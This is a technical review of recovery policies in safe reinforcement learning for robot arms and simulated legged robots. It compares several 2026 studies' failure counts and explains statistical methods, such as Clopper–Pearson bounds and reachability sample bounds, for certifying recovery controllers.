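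The simulated experiments used four tasks in which a robot arm pushes an object or hits a ball. Each recovery policy learned from 120 scripted demonstrations, and the world model learned from 20,000 to 200,000 recorded sequences that contained failures. During a million steps of further training, the number of failed episodes ranged from 879 in the ball task to 3,393 in a task with a fragile object. On average, this was 43.6% fewer than the same learner had without a critic and recovery policy.

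For three tasks on a real arm, people recorded 40 to 80 demonstrations each of completing the task, recovering and failing. This took 30 to 60 minutes per task. In 50 training episodes per task, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures than without protection. The failure counts appear only in a chart and include every failing time step, so one long collision could count many times.

Li, Lei and colleagues also report that the protected learner's performance on the real arm improved by an average of 11.3% from where its policies started. By the same calculation, the unprotected learner improved by 15.0%, though from lower starting points. The protected learner finished ahead in two of the three tasks, but all the differences were within the reported spread.

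Their analysis explains why replacing risky actions could improve performance as well as safety. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the task policy would earn on average from the same state. It makes three assumptions:

1. The task policy sometimes proposes risky actions.
2. In every state, the recovery policy chooses a safe action with probability at least 1 − ε.
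3. The average advantage of safe actions exceeds that of risky ones by at least δ.

If p is the average probability of a risky proposal, the switch improves performance by at least

pδ(1 − ε),

less an error term proportional to ε. With p = 10%, δ = 2 and ε = 5%, the gain is 0.19 before the error term.

The second assumption rules out dead ends and assumes most of what a recovery policy has to learn. The analysis does not cover how many demonstrations that learning would take. The third assumption is about the average safe action, but the proof needs it to hold for the actions the recovery policy chooses. For example, a policy that freezes the arm might be safe and still receive less reward than a risky push would.

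### Switching when the critic lacks data

A critic may predict a low risk only because its data contain nothing similar to the current situation. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, October 2026) therefore uses a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. An ensemble of critics could also estimate uncertainty, but it took 8.2 milliseconds per decision on the robot, compared with 2.6 for the new critic.

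Shithil and Liu had human operators demonstrate how to return to safety from near-failure, 150 times for each of two simulated tasks and 200 times for a real robot arm inserting a USB connector. The recovery policy learned only from these demonstrations and stayed fixed during online training. Shithil and Liu then trained the arm in three separate three-hour sessions, each with at most 108,000 steps at ten actions per second.

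With the recovery policy, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events per session, such as excessive force or contact with the motherboard. SERL, an existing system for reinforcement learning on real robots, averaged 56 without a recovery policy. The final success rate was 83%, compared with 71% for SERL. Under familiar conditions, the critic detected 82% of the runs that ended in failure, but this fell to 57% when the experimenters added distracting objects and rearranged cables.

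### Learning from data that two controllers produced

When a recovery policy takes over, the data include actions that the task policy did not choose. This is a problem for PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, because it assumes that the policy it is improving produced the data. In *SafeExplorer* (July 2026), Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues derive a corrected gradient.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the resulting states. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. To improve the task policy, the learner needs to know how the sum changes with the policy's parameters θ. The recovery policy's actions don't depend on θ, so their terms drop out. The correct gradient is

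E[R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where R is the total reward of the run, ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and the sum includes only the steps that the task policy controlled. The rewards from the other steps still count towards R. Reweighting the data, the usual correction, does not work if the recovery policy is deterministic, because the weights are then undefined. The proof requires a switching rule that depends only on the state. It covers the gradient itself, not the approximations that PPO adds.

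In these experiments, the safe region contains the states within a certain distance of a nominal upright pose, and it grows during training. The recovery policy takes over as soon as the robot leaves this region and hands back control when the robot returns. A fall ends the episode, so the experiments only test recovery before the robot has fallen.

Daneshmand and colleagues also change how the learner values an intervention. If the robot returns to the region after k steps, the value of the state where the intervention began is γᵏ times the value of the state where it ended, so longer interventions reduce the value more. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average intervention lasted 159 steps, or about eight seconds. With γ = 0.99, an intervention of that length reduces the value of everything that follows to 20%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average was five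 steps, which reduces it to 95%.

Finally, the task policy imitates the recovery policy, but only in interventions that succeeded. This matters most on Ant, where the recovery policy is unreliable. Daneshmand and colleagues trained one task policy with this selective imitation and another without it, recorded the states in which each left the safe region, and restarted the same recovery policy from those states. The recovery policy avoided a fall in 91.3% of cases when starting from the states of the task policy trained with selective imitation, compared with 70.4% for the other.

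The recovery policy was identical in both tests, so the difference comes from the states where it had to take over. The first task policy also left the region less often, 16,366 times versus 35,150. Together, these two effects reduced failed recoveries from about 10,400 to 1,400. On HalfCheetah and the simulated quadruped Go1, imitation reduced exits but did not raise the recovery rate. Each figure comes from a single training run.

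### Falls before the counting starts

SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by large factors compared with PPO without a recovery policy, but the headline figures exclude falls that happened while the recovery policy was learning.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction without these | Reduction with these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
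| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

Reusing the recovery policy spreads the falls needed to train it across several training runs. Daneshmand and colleagues calculate that over 40 runs, the reduction on Ant would be 29-fold. They also point out that the falls needed to train the recovery policy can happen in simulation or in a protective rig.

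A recovery policy may not be the safest choice for a single run. CPO, which penalises falls and has no recovery policy, fell 838 times on Ant. SafeExplorer fell about as often during task training, but 22 times as often as CPO when the recovery policy's own falls are included. But CPO earned less than half as much reward as SafeExplorer, and on Go1 it fell more than twice as often as PPO.

The other methods also need failures before counting begins. Li, Lei and colleagues added noise to their simulated policy and recorded the failures. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs to help set their thresholds, more than the 41 unsafe events per session that their method avoided compared with SERL. Deliberate failures may do less damage than accidental ones, and experimenters can reuse the data, but a fair total would include those failures.

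A poor recovery policy can also be worse than none. When Daneshmand and colleagues used weak recovery policies on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, the robot fell about three times as often as with PPO alone. They recommend first testing a recovery policy on states from which the robot would otherwise fall. In these experiments, this test predicted how useful the policy would be during training, but the reward the policy had earned in its own training did not.

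### Starting from the failure itself

*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) tested return after a failure. It used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model attempted simulated household tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf, and the researchers recorded its failures. These included collisions and dropped objects, but also missed grasps and misplaced objects, so many were not safety violations.

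For each failure, one person marked the interval in which it must have begun, then took control from ten moments within that interval and tried to complete the task. These attempts succeeded 89% of the time, so most of the states were recoverable. Collecting 2,400 successful recoveries took 14 hours of active control and 5.4 hours of marking. The model was trained on 2,320 of these recoveries, which came from 232 failures and contain about 800,000 samples.

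Li, Yan and colleagues tested each policy by starting it three times from the midpoint of each marked interval in 384 other failures. Some of these starting points may come slightly before the failure. A policy succeeded if it completed the original task within 1,200 steps, or one minute, which is a stricter criterion than returning to a safe state.

| Training after the failures | Recovery, three easier levels | Recovery, two harder levels | Success from normal starts |
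|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 7.6% | 43.9% |
| More of the original demonstrations | 22.5% | 6.0% | 46.2% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 36.8% | 14.0% |
| Half demonstrations, half recoveries | 45.3% | 26.2% | 27.5% |

All the retrained policies received the same number of updates, so longer training alone does not explain the improvement. Some of the failures were easy, since the original policy sometimes recovered when it got another try. But in 154 of the 240 easier cases, the original policy failed all three times, and the policy trained on recoveries succeeded in 46.8% of attempts from those starts. Across tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 73.6.

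The same training made the policy much worse at the task from a normal start. Part of this decline was in speed, because the policy imitated slow human movements. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 took over 10% longer than an average demonstration. Mixing in the original demonstrations reduced the decline but also lowered the recovery rate. Each result comes from one training run, one original policy and one human operator.

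### The reported counts

In the table, a dash marks a figure the paper does not report. "Chart only" means the paper gives no number in the text or tables. Where a cell lists three figures for Daneshmand and colleagues, they are for HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1.

| Experiment | Data for the recovery policy | Further training | Violations during that training | Recovery success rate | Seeds or runs | Setting | When recovery starts |
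|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | 8,000–20,000 samples per task | – | Chart only | – | 10 | Simulation | Before a violation |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | 6,000 samples | – | Chart only | – | 3 | Surgical robot | Before a violation |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | 120 demonstrations per task | 1 million steps | 879–3,393 failed episodes | – | 3 | Simulation | Before a violation |
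| Li, Lei and colleagues | 40–80 demonstrations per task | 50 episodes | Chart only | – | – | Robot arm | Before a violation |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | 4, 2 and 5 million steps | 8, 8 and 16 million steps | 15, 866 and 830 falls | 99.8%, 91.3% and 97.0% (one run each) | 10 | Simulation | Outside the safe region, before a fall |
| Shithil and Liu | 150 demonstrations per task | – | 154 and 310 unsafe events | – | 5 | Simulation | Before a violation |
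| Shithil and Liu | 200 demonstrations | 3 hours | 15 unsafe events | – | 3 | Robot arm | Before a violation |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | 2,320 demonstrations | None after the 12,134 offline updates | Not applicable | 51.9% on easier levels, 36.8% on harder ones | 1 | Simulation | Around or after a failure |

None of the three hardware experiments reports how often the recovery policy succeeded after taking over. A low violation count could mean that the recovery policy is very good at recovering, or that the task policy rarely requires it. The success rates from the two simulation studies are not comparable, because one counts robots that returned to the safe region without falling and the other counts completed tasks.

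The amounts of data differ partly because the recovery policies learned in different ways. The policies of Daneshmand and colleagues learned by trial and error from random poses, with a reset after every attempt. Others learned from demonstrations by people or scripts that could already recover. The count of 120 demonstrations doesn't include the work of writing the script, just as the sample counts for shields with proofs don't include the work of designing the backup controller.

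### Policy, data or switching rule?

Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the same offline data to every method that used a safety critic, so Recovery RL's advantage over those methods came from how it used the data. In the block task, Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on these data, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm. It still did well with 1,000 samples instead of 20,000, but much worse with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, the 1,000 samples included only about 18 violations.

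The experiments with SEVI provide the clearest evidence about the switching rule, because several versions shared one recovery policy.

| Unsafe events during training | Removing a block from a stack | Transporting a nut | Inserting a USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, no recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Recovery policy, standard risk estimate | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| Recovery policy, SEVI's risk and uncertainty estimates | 154 | 310 | 15 |

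Between 43% and 66% of the total reduction came with the recovery policy and a standard critic, and the rest came with the new critic and its switching rule. The uncertainty estimate was the important part of the new critic. When Shithil and Liu used only its risk estimate to decide when to switch, the counts were 234, 360 and 32, about the same as with the standard critic. The first step in the table combines two changes, the recovery policy and the extra data, since SERL had neither.

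Li, Lei and colleagues replaced one component at a time. Replacing the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's increased the number of failed episodes by 14% to 92%. Replacing the recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions increased it by 11% to 130%. Both changes did the most harm in the ball task. In a task where the arm had to avoid a vase, the differences were well within the variation between runs. The planner did not use the recovery demonstrations, so the second comparison does not separate the value of a learned recovery policy from the value of its data either.

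SafeExplorer's results also depend heavily on what the task policy learns from interventions. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to PPO, with the same recovery policy and switching rule as SafeExplorer. On Ant, this version fell 51,987 times, 60 times as often as SafeExplorer and more often than PPO with no recovery policy. This did not test the original Recovery RL, in which a risky proposed action can trigger the takeover. In the adapted version, only the state can trigger it, so the task policy's overridden proposals don't affect what happens, and relabelling the recovery actions with them adds only noise to the gradient.

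On Ant, the full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, but no version with the corrected gradient and without selective imitation reached it in any of ten runs. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the robot fell 90 times in the evaluation under the full method, compared with 460 under the next-best version and 939 under PPO. Much of the full method's benefit on Ant therefore came from a task policy that had learned to stay upright without help. On Go1, the task policy still partly depended on the recovery policy, which controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training.

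The weakest component also differs between tasks. In the block task, the recovery policy was in control during at least 95% of Recovery RL's violations, so either it failed or the switch to it came too late. On the surgical robot, it was not in control during any violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time.

FailPoint-X isolates the effect of the data most clearly, because it kept the amount of training equal and used no switching rule. But it does not show whether the benefit came from the human's corrective actions or from seeing more failure states. Adding the original policy's failed runs and a learned estimate of value raised the recovery rate by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 5.1.

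A switching rule might also avoid the loss of success from normal starts. The original policy would act until it failed, and the policy trained on recoveries would then take over. The original policy succeeds in 44% of normal runs, and the recovery-trained policy recovered in about 46% of all failure tests. If it recovered at the same rate in the other 56% of normal runs, about 70% would succeed overall. This is a rough estimate, because the test failures were a selected sample and the switch would have to recognise every failure in time. Li, Yan and colleagues did not test this combination.

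## How many test runs certify a recovery controller?

A controller that took billions of simulated steps to train may need only a few hundred test runs, because the tester has to estimate only one number, the probability that the finished controller fails in a run. The number of tests doesn't depend on the number of state variables, the size of the neural network or the amount of training data.

Each run starts from a randomly drawn state and ends in success or failure. Before testing a recovery controller, the tester has to decide whether failure includes causing further damage as well as missing the time limit. Both criteria matter. When GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested controllers on ordinary tasks in *CORE-RL*, a simulated car trained with PPO completed its task in all 10,000 runs but exceeded its safety limit in 19.5% of them. Those runs did not start in unsafe states, but the same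 statistical methods apply wherever runs start.

### If every run succeeds

If a controller's true failure rate is ε or more, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The tester wants this probability to be no more than δ, so that an unacceptable controller rarely passes. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99.9% confidence |
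|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

Making the limit on a controller's failure rate ten times as strict takes ten times as many runs, but reducing δ, the chance of passing a bad controller, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 takes only 2.3 times as many. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) therefore suggests choosing a very small δ, such as 0.001.

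After N runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. Robot experiments often have too few runs for this limit to be reassuring. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8% after 50. For the Tiangong robot, which got up after all 34 falls that did not trigger a protection stop, the limit is 8.4%.

### If some runs fail

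With k failures in N runs, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (N choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for k = 0 it reduces to the rule above. If the Tiangong robot's eight protection stops count as failures, its limit rises from 8.4% to 32%. The table shows how many runs are needed as the number of failures rises. The middle column comes from GS and colleagues.

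| Failures observed | Runs to support a rate below 5% at 90% confidence | Runs to support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |
| 10 | 306 | 1,693 |

A test that allows no failures is short, but it rejects many good controllers. A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs meets a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the tester plans 1,693 runs and accepts up to ten failures, the same controller has about a 77% chance of passing.

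Testers have to set the plan before testing starts. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, which saves effort but invalidates the ordinary bound. For example, a tester might plan 299 runs and, if exactly one fails, add 174 more in the hope that they all succeed. A controller with a 1% failure rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testers who want to check results as they come in need a method designed for that, such as the e-values in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026).

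### Choosing a controller and testing it

The test runs must also be new. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, call this the holdout method, in which the test data play no part in training. A tester who uses runs to choose a controller cannot use the same runs to certify it. If 20 versions of a controller each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of them completes 299 runs without a failure is 64%. The tester can either retest the chosen version on new runs or divide δ by 20, which raises the requirement to 597 runs without a failure per version and covers all 20 at once.

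GS and colleagues made the same correction because they tested each controller under several noise conditions. One simulated car failed in 460 of 10,000 runs without noise. For a single condition at 90% confidence, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been about 4.9%, just within the permitted 5%. Correcting for nine conditions raised the limit to 5.1%, so the car failed the test.

A certificate can be less than 95% likely to be true even when the test is correct. The confidence level limits how often bad controllers pass, but if most candidates are bad, many of the controllers that pass will also be bad. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates fail in just over 1% of runs and the other ten fail in 0.1%. After 299 runs each, about four or five of the bad controllers and seven of the good ones would pass, so more than a third of the certificates would be false.

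*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measured this effect for a related certificate in offline reinforcement learning. Its procedure issued false certificates in fewer than 10% of repetitions on every task, as its theorem guarantees. But of the certificates it issued, between 7% and almost 100% were false, depending on the task. The percentage was highest on tasks where fewer than 5% of repetitions produced a certificate.

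### What the certificate covers

A certificate assumes that the starting states are drawn as in the test and that the dynamics and controller stay the same. If only the starting states change, and none is more than C times as frequent in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most C times the certified limit. With C = 10, a 1% limit becomes 10%. This worst case occurs if the controller always fails from a set of starting states that make up 1% of the test and 10% of use, and never fails from any others. To guarantee a 1% limit in use, the tester would have to certify 0.1% in the test, which takes 2,995 runs without a failure instead of 299.

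C is a coverage ratio like the one for training data, and it is infinite for starting states that occur in use but never in the test. A thousand successful recoveries from falls onto the back therefore give no upper bound on the failure rate after falls onto the face.

A change in sensing or dynamics can affect a controller's failure rate much more than a change in starting states. GS and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot trained with TRPO-Lag, a relative of PPO-Lag. With perfect sensors, it failed in 0.81% of 10,000 runs and passed easily. With sensor noise of 5% of each reading's range, it failed in 92% of runs, rarely completing its task but never exceeding its safety limit. More runs with perfect sensors would not have revealed this sensitivity to noise, and simulated tests similarly certify a controller only for the simulator.

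The certificate also lapses if the controller keeps learning. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the new policy produces different trajectories. It extends the guarantee by adding a margin for the change, but this requires a known limit on the change's effect. Without that limit, every update requires a new test. *Physical AI* notes that changing the control rate or the observation history also changes the system under test.

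Finally, the runs have to be independent. In a simulator, the tester can draw a new starting state and new noise for every run. Physical runs often share an operator, a setup or a warm motor. If 300 runs come from ten sessions and the outcomes within each session are always the same, the tester has only ten independent results. Ten clean results support a failure rate below 26%, while 300 independent clean results would support one below 1%.

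### The price of covering every starting state

A controller with a failure rate below 1% can still fail every time it starts in some small region of states. If the starting states fill a six-dimensional ball of radius 1, a region of radius 0.1 occupies a millionth of its volume. A test of 299 runs has a 0.03% chance of starting there at least once. A 95% chance would require about three million runs.

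In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) calculate how many samples are enough to avoid such gaps when estimating the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at time T after starting somewhere in a given region. Each sample is the end state of one run. Every reachable state must lie within a distance r of the estimated set, and every state in the estimated set must lie within r of a reachable state.

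Their upper bound could certify recovery from a region outside the safe set, although they do not discuss this use. Suppose every state reachable at time T is within r of a sampled end state, and every sampled end state is inside the safe set, more than r from its boundary. Then the system will be in the safe set at time T wherever in the region it starts, including from states the tester never tried.

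The cost depends on how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, two trajectories that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(LT) apart at time T. To be sure that the end states leave no gaps larger than r, the starting states must leave none larger than r·e^(−LT). For a region about the size of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, this takes on the order of

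(e^(LT)/r)ⁿ

samples. The table gives the values for L = 1, T = 2 and r = 0.1, along with the paper's full bounds at 95% confidence.

| State variables | (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ | Samples needed in the worst case | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,500 | 1,600 | 1.4 million |
| 6 | 160 billion | 2.9 billion | 28 quadrillion |

The theorem assumes a fixed controller, no disturbances during the run and a known L. The starting region must not have thin spikes, and the tester must sample every part of it with at least a minimum density. The figures in the last column are for uniform sampling.

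These sample counts are higher than many recovery controllers need, because L is only an upper limit on how fast trajectories could separate. If each of six state variables follows x′ = −x, where x′ is now its rate of change, L is still 1, but all distances shrink by a factor of 7.4 in two time units. Ignoring constant factors, the tester then needs six samples instead of 160 billion. To rely on the smaller number, the tester has to know that the controller brings trajectories together throughout the region. Liu and colleagues suggest using such structure in future work to reduce the number of samples.

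The lower bound also does not apply when testers choose each start based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms. By their fitted trends, halving the error with random starts takes 12 times as many samples for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. Choosing the starts lowers these factors to 7 and 23, but they still rise steeply with dimension.

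### Sets that the system may leave for a while

Liu and Mallada's recurrent control barrier functions use the same limit on separation to check a whole group of starting states with one trajectory. They also replace the invariant set, which can be hard to compute, with a recurrent set, which the system must always be able to return to within a time τ.

From every state x₀ in the set, and from states slightly outside it, some input must make the barrier function h satisfy

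e^(γt) h(xₜ) ≥ h(x₀)

at some time t no later than τ, where γ is positive and may differ inside and outside the set. If the system starts inside, h(x₀) is at least zero, so h(xₜ) must be too, and the system is back in the set at time t. If it starts outside at h = −1, with γ = 0.5 and t = 2, h must rise to at least −0.37. As with the usual barrier condition, the system gets ever closer to the set but may never arrive. Liu and Mallada mention such starts only informally, and their safety theorem covers starts inside the set.

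The simplest choice for h is the distance to the set's boundary, counted as negative outside the set. To check a cell of radius r, the tester simulates a trajectory from its centre. Any other trajectory from the cell with the same inputs stays within r·e^(Lt) of the simulated one. For example, with r = 0.05 and L = 1, it is at most 0.14 away after one time unit. If the simulated trajectory is then 0.2 inside the set, all the others are inside too. The same argument works for cells outside the set, so it can certify recovery by a deadline.

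If the margin is too small, the algorithm splits the cell into 3ⁿ smaller ones for n state variables, which is 27 for three variables and 729 for six. Liu and Mallada tested it with 3,000 input signals per cell on a three-variable problem in which one aircraft tries to avoid another. At the finest resolution, the algorithm took 20 seconds, compared with 84 for a standard method. At coarser resolutions, the standard method missed between 5% and 49% of the states from which a collision was unavoidable. The new one missed none, but it classed some safe states as unsafe. It is still unknown how this error depends on the number of samples.

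The published safety theorem has a gap because it lets different inputs satisfy its two conditions. From every state in the set, some input must avoid the unsafe region for a time τ, and some input must return the system to the set within τ. For example, a car that cannot stop on a one-way ring road might avoid a hazard for time τ by driving slowly, but return to its starting point within τ only by driving fast through the hazard. A fixed controller produces only one trajectory from each state, so the tester should check both conditions along that trajectory, which closes the gap.

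In *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025), the system can leave the recurrent set without becoming unsafe, because the recurrent set is smaller than the safe set. A simple model plans a safe motion, and the full system follows it with some error. The error may grow temporarily, but within each period τ it must fall quickly enough for the system to stay safe. The theorem assumes that the system starts inside the recurrent set, so it does not cover recovery from a violation. With disturbances, the guarantee is only that the system stays within a set somewhat larger than the original safe set.

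### A recovery envelope for changing conditions

A certificate for fixed dynamics is of little use if conditions change often. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to predict which changes a learning controller can handle. A neural network summarises recent transitions as a point in an abstract space, and a second network forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the current and forecast points measures the expected change.

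Tomashevskiy collects past changes after which the rate of safety violations stayed below a chosen level over a recovery period, and sets a threshold at a quantile of their sizes. If the forecast change exceeds this threshold, the controller applies a stricter safety limit and replaces actions that look too risky. "Recovery" here refers to the average violation rate after a change, not to a return from a particular unsafe state.

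This calibration is flawed because it uses only the changes that ended in recovery. If the controller recovered from ten changes of a certain size and failed on ninety, the ninety failures would not affect the threshold. A tester could instead count successes and failures among all changes up to a given size and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, 299 independent changes without a failure would support a failure rate below 1% for similar future changes.

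Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic, with ten 20,000-step training runs for each version. In the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic conditions, the car was in violation 4.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% without the method. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the rates were 4.0% with the method and 7.0% without it. A version that only replaced risky actions did better in this later period, at 3.1%.

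However, conditions changed with a probability of one half at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes. The results therefore show fewer violations under constant change, but they do not measure recovery from any single change. Tomashevskiy tested only one environment and did not report how well the car performed its task. The safety argument also assumes that the controller's risk estimates rank the available actions correctly.
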